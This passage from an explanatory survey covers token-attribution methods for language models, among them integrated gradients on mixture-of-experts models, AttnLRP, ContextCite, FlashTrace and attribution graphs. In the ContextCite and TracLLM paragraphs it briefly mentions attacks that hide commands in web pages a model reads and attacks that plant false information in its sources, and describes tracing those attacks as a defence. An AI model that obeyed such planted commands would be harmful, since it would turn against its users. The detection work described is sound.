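The choice of target score had a similar effect. Rankings based on the logit, the probability and the log probability of the same target token had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The gradients of the probability and the log probability are proportional at any single point, so the plain gradient would rank the input tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it adds up gradients along a path, and using the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where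 the target token is already likely.

These figures come from one method, one model and short answers. The model's own tokens could receive a quite different share of the credit in a long answer.

### When completeness fails

OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As integrated gradients moves the input from the baseline to the actual text, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump.

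A one-variable example shows why this breaks completeness. Suppose the router uses one expert, which outputs x, for inputs up to 0.5, and another, which outputs 3x, for larger inputs. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 3. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 3 on the second, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 2. The missing 1 comes from the jump in output from 0.5 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, which the slopes on either side don't include. If the analyst fixes the expert chosen for the actual input, the function is 3x throughout and the score is 3.

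In OLMoE, the median gap between the scores' total and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Fixing the choice of experts reduced the gap to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, which fills in hidden tokens in several passes instead of writing from left to right. The fill-in order stayed fixed during the calculation, and the gap in one version generally shrank with more steps, to 13% with 2,048. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

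This affects how the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies. The theorem limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model's behaviour near an input. Nguyen points out that integrated gradients is not complete on OLMoE, so the theorem does not cover it there, but this does not make the method any better at describing local behaviour. The theorem still covers Shapley values, which remain complete even if the output jumps because they add up differences between outputs and do not use slopes.

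An incomplete attribution can still rank tokens usefully. On OLMoE, the integrated gradients ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the predicted tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The completeness gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22).

### Why attention weights are a weak guide

In a language model, attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The weights resemble an attribution because they are positive, add up to 1 and need no extra calculation, but they show only how strongly the model draws on each token, not what information it takes. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the average, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5.

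Attention also covers only part of the network. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, cite evidence that language models store much of their factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add that one can often change the attention weights without changing the prediction much. As with vision transformers, the weights are the same whichever output the user wants to explain.

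### AttnLRP: relevance rules for attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the target score back through the model, dividing it among the units in each layer. Achtibat and colleagues extended it to the parts of a transformer that the standard rules handle badly. Their method, AttnLRP, has a separate rule for each of three operations.

The first operation multiplies attention weights by values and sums the products. AttnLRP divides the output's relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between its weight and its value. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −4. The products are 3 and −1, and the output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the first token's weight and value receive 1.5 each, and the second token's receive −0.5 each. The equal split is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline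 of zero. Gradient times input would count each product twice, once for the weight and once for the value.

The second operation is *softmax*, which turns raw attention scores x1, …, xn into the weights s1, …, sn by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If the weights have relevances R1, …, Rn, the raw score xi receives

xi · (Ri − si · Σj Rj)

Softmax turns raw scores of 1 and −1 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, both raw scores receive a relevance of 0.12, because the high first score and the low second score both raise the first weight. The remaining 0.76 is not assigned to any token. Achtibat and colleagues treat it as a hidden constant, because softmax produces positive weights even when every raw score is zero. Earlier rules that forced all the relevance onto the tokens could produce extremely large relevance scores.

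The third operation, normalisation, divides a token's numbers by a measure of their size. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input would give them a total score of nearly zero and the relevance would disappear. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. For film reviews and Wikipedia text, they removed tokens from the input to the language model LLaMa 2 in order of score, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For questions about a text, they used the model Mixtral and checked how often the highest-scored token lay in the part marked as the answer. Higher is better in every column.

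| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia, next token | Answer located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Attention rollout did worse than random scores on both removal tests. Attention was far more useful when combined with gradients for a particular output. AttnLRP scored best in all three columns, but on the Mixtral questions another method overlapped more with the whole marked answer (0.83, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP).

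The rule of splitting each product equally makes the scores depend on the network's internal structure, as with Deep SHAP. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing relevance methods for transformers fail to conserve relevance because they ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text.

### ContextCite: removing passages at random

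When a model answers from documents, users usually want to know which sentence a statement came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer this by removing sentences at random and recording how the probability of the statement changes. The method needs no access to the model's internal parts, only to its probabilities:

1. Divide the documents into sentences.
2. Draw random selections in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
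3. For each selection, compute the probability p that the model would produce the original statement. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear function better.
5. Fit a linear function of ones and zeros that record which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

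This method resembles LIME but doesn't give extra weight to selections close to the original. The penalty saves computation because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs.

Repetition lowers the scores. Suppose a statement's score is 1 if at least one of several equivalent sentences is present and 0 otherwise. With two equivalent sentences, an unpenalised fit gives each an attribution score of 0.5, which is better than the 0 each would get from being removed alone. With five, each gets only about 0.06, and the penalty may reduce those scores to 0. Pramanik and colleagues criticise ContextCite for this sensitivity to redundancy. They also object that it works only on sentences, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on single words too.

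On summaries and two kinds of question answering, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and the removal of single sentences. One test measured how well the scores predict the effect of random removals, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to random removals. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

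Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried three practical uses:

- *Checking answers*: Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scored sentences instead of the whole text.
- *Improving answers*: the same model answered questions better after the researchers cut the text down to those sentences.
- *Finding planted instructions*: attackers can hide commands in a web page that a model will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden command first in more than 95% of cases.

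The last result is the strongest, because the researchers knew where the command was. But a high score shows only that a sentence influenced the model's statement, which the sentence may not support. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the answer. The method is therefore useful for tracing errors, but the highlighted sentences are not reliable citations.

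Running the model on many versions of a long text takes a lot of computation. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the computation with a guided search for the passages behind an output, and combine several contribution scores to improve accuracy. They propose using it to investigate past attacks, including those that plant false information in a model's sources. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapted LIME and SHAP to summaries and answers, and found that the scores could be more faithful than language models' explanations of their own output.

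### FlashTrace: following credit through a chain of reasoning

Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so even more of the credit goes to the model's own tokens. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B find several facts scattered through a long text, with and without written reasoning. Its answers were correct in both cases. With reasoning, the share of AttnLRP's credit that reached the original text fell from 19% to 7%, and the share of relevant tokens that ranked in the top 10% of the text's tokens by credit fell from 26% to 9%.

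Their method, FlashTrace, follows the credit back in stages. It first divides the credit for the answer between the original text and the reasoning. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the credit they received, and asks what led to them. If w(0) and w(1) are the scores of the original text in the two stages and ρ is the share of credit that the reasoning received in the first, the final scores are

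w = w(0) + ρ · w(1)

Suppose 15% of the credit for an answer goes to sentence A, 5% to sentence B and 80% to the reasoning. Of the credit for the reasoning, 10% goes to A, 40% to B and 50% to earlier reasoning steps. Sentence A then has a total of 0.15 + 0.8·0.10 = 0.23, and B has 0.05 + 0.8·0.40 = 0.37. B mattered more, but mainly through the reasoning. The remaining 0.40 belongs to the earlier reasoning steps, and further stages would trace more of it.

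Within each stage, FlashTrace measures how much smaller a token's internal representation y would be without the contribution z from some source:

score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖y‖ adds up the absolute values of the numbers in y. For y = (4, −2) and z = (3, −1), the score is 6 − 2 = 4. A contribution that works against y scores zero, so unlike AttnLRP, FlashTrace cannot show evidence against an answer.

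FlashTrace is fast because it handles all target tokens together. A source token sends the same information to every later token, and only the attention weight differs. FlashTrace therefore adds up the weights first and processes each source token once, instead of once for every target token. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes.

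On four tasks in which the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, while the best competing method ranked between 17% and 25% there. The advantage was much smaller when the model only had to look up facts, and on some of these tasks another method did slightly better. FlashTrace treats the reasoning tokens together, which made it about 15 times faster than a version that traces each one separately, but 6% to 10% worse on two faithfulness tests.

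### Explaining a wrong word

A developer who finds an error usually wants to know why the model chose the wrong word instead of the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, therefore apply AttnLRP to the difference between the two logits:

target score = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. A positive score means that a token favoured the wrong choice, and a negative score means it favoured the right one.

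Researchers collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. They analyzed only the roughly 200 failures that could be fixed by replacing one identifiable wrong token, so the findings provide little evidence about errors that build up gradually.

In one case, the smallest model wrote a comma even though the instructions forbade commas. The word "commas" in the instructions did not get the negative score it should have had, though it clearly did in a larger model. On all four tests, the most common pattern was that a model gave too little weight to a relevant token. On three of them, the researchers could plausibly explain most of the errors from the heatmap alone. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, a model wrote 0 as the next digit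 instead of 1, and no word in the prompt accounts for this arithmetic error.

People made these judgements knowing the right answer, which makes it easier to find a token that "should" have mattered. A better test is whether the scores help to change the output. On average, hiding about two of the highest-scored tokens was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

Tan and colleagues also found that the scores became more negative in larger models and later in training, which they take as evidence that the models improved for the right reasons. But the scores roughly add up to the difference between the logits, which has to become negative when a model corrects its error, whatever the reason for the correction. The change in the instructions' scores from non-negative to clearly negative is more informative, because the change could have occurred elsewhere in the text.

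Attribution can also reveal patterns in a model's behavior that are not errors. Users often put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. Datta, Wang and colleagues found in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* that later examples generally received higher scores than earlier ones. Methods that do not use gradients had shown the same bias.

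### From words to the parts of the network

The same arithmetic can assign credit to internal parts of a network as well as to words. An earlier example had two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output 2·h1 + h2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the output is 5 and relevance propagation gives the inputs scores of 7 and −2. A network that computes 7·x1 − x2 has the same output and input scores. Only the intermediate scores show that in the first network, x2 lowers the output by 4 through h1 and raises it by 2 through h2. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of such contributions, with network parts as points and the credit passed between them as lines.

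Tan and colleagues built these graphs for failures that the heatmap did not explain. In one, a model repeated the user's request as instructed but then began its answer with "First" instead of the required opening bracket. Both options had strong support in the prompt. In the graph, support for the bracket doubled in layer 16 and briefly exceeded support for "First", but "First" gained more in the later layers. The graph does not show why the later layers favoured "First".

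Each point in these graphs stands for the model's whole representation of one token at one layer. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs are more detailed. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained *transcoders*, substitute components that express a layer's calculation through many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might stand for a place name or a grammatical role. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed, so that one feature's effect on another is linear. The size of that effect is then the first feature's activation times a fixed slope, which is again gradient times input. According to Tan and colleagues, such graphs can reveal fine detail, but they take a lot of computation and expert work, usually cover only short prompts, and need new transcoders for every model.

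A relevance score for a part inside the model is only a hypothesis about that part's role until someone tests it by changing the part. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a unit in the language model Phi-1.5 that helped it complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". The unit was most active on sentences about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another unit related to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. This confirms that changing the units can change what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the first unit was responsible for "Arctic", because the researchers changed both units at once and pushed one far beyond its usual activity.

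A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues, similarly describes input attribution as showing which inputs matter, but not the computations that link them to the output. It recommends attribution scores for debugging, first audits and deciding what to examine more closely, but considers them insufficient when a safety decision depends on how the model reached its answer. Such decisions, according to the survey, need *mechanistic* evidence, which comes from changing internal parts of the model and observing the effect.

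Barez and colleagues acknowledge that internal analysis may find one route to an answer and miss others, and that knowing a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They also note that most methods for tracing these internal routes explain a single generated token. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is as hard to trace through the network's parts as through the words.
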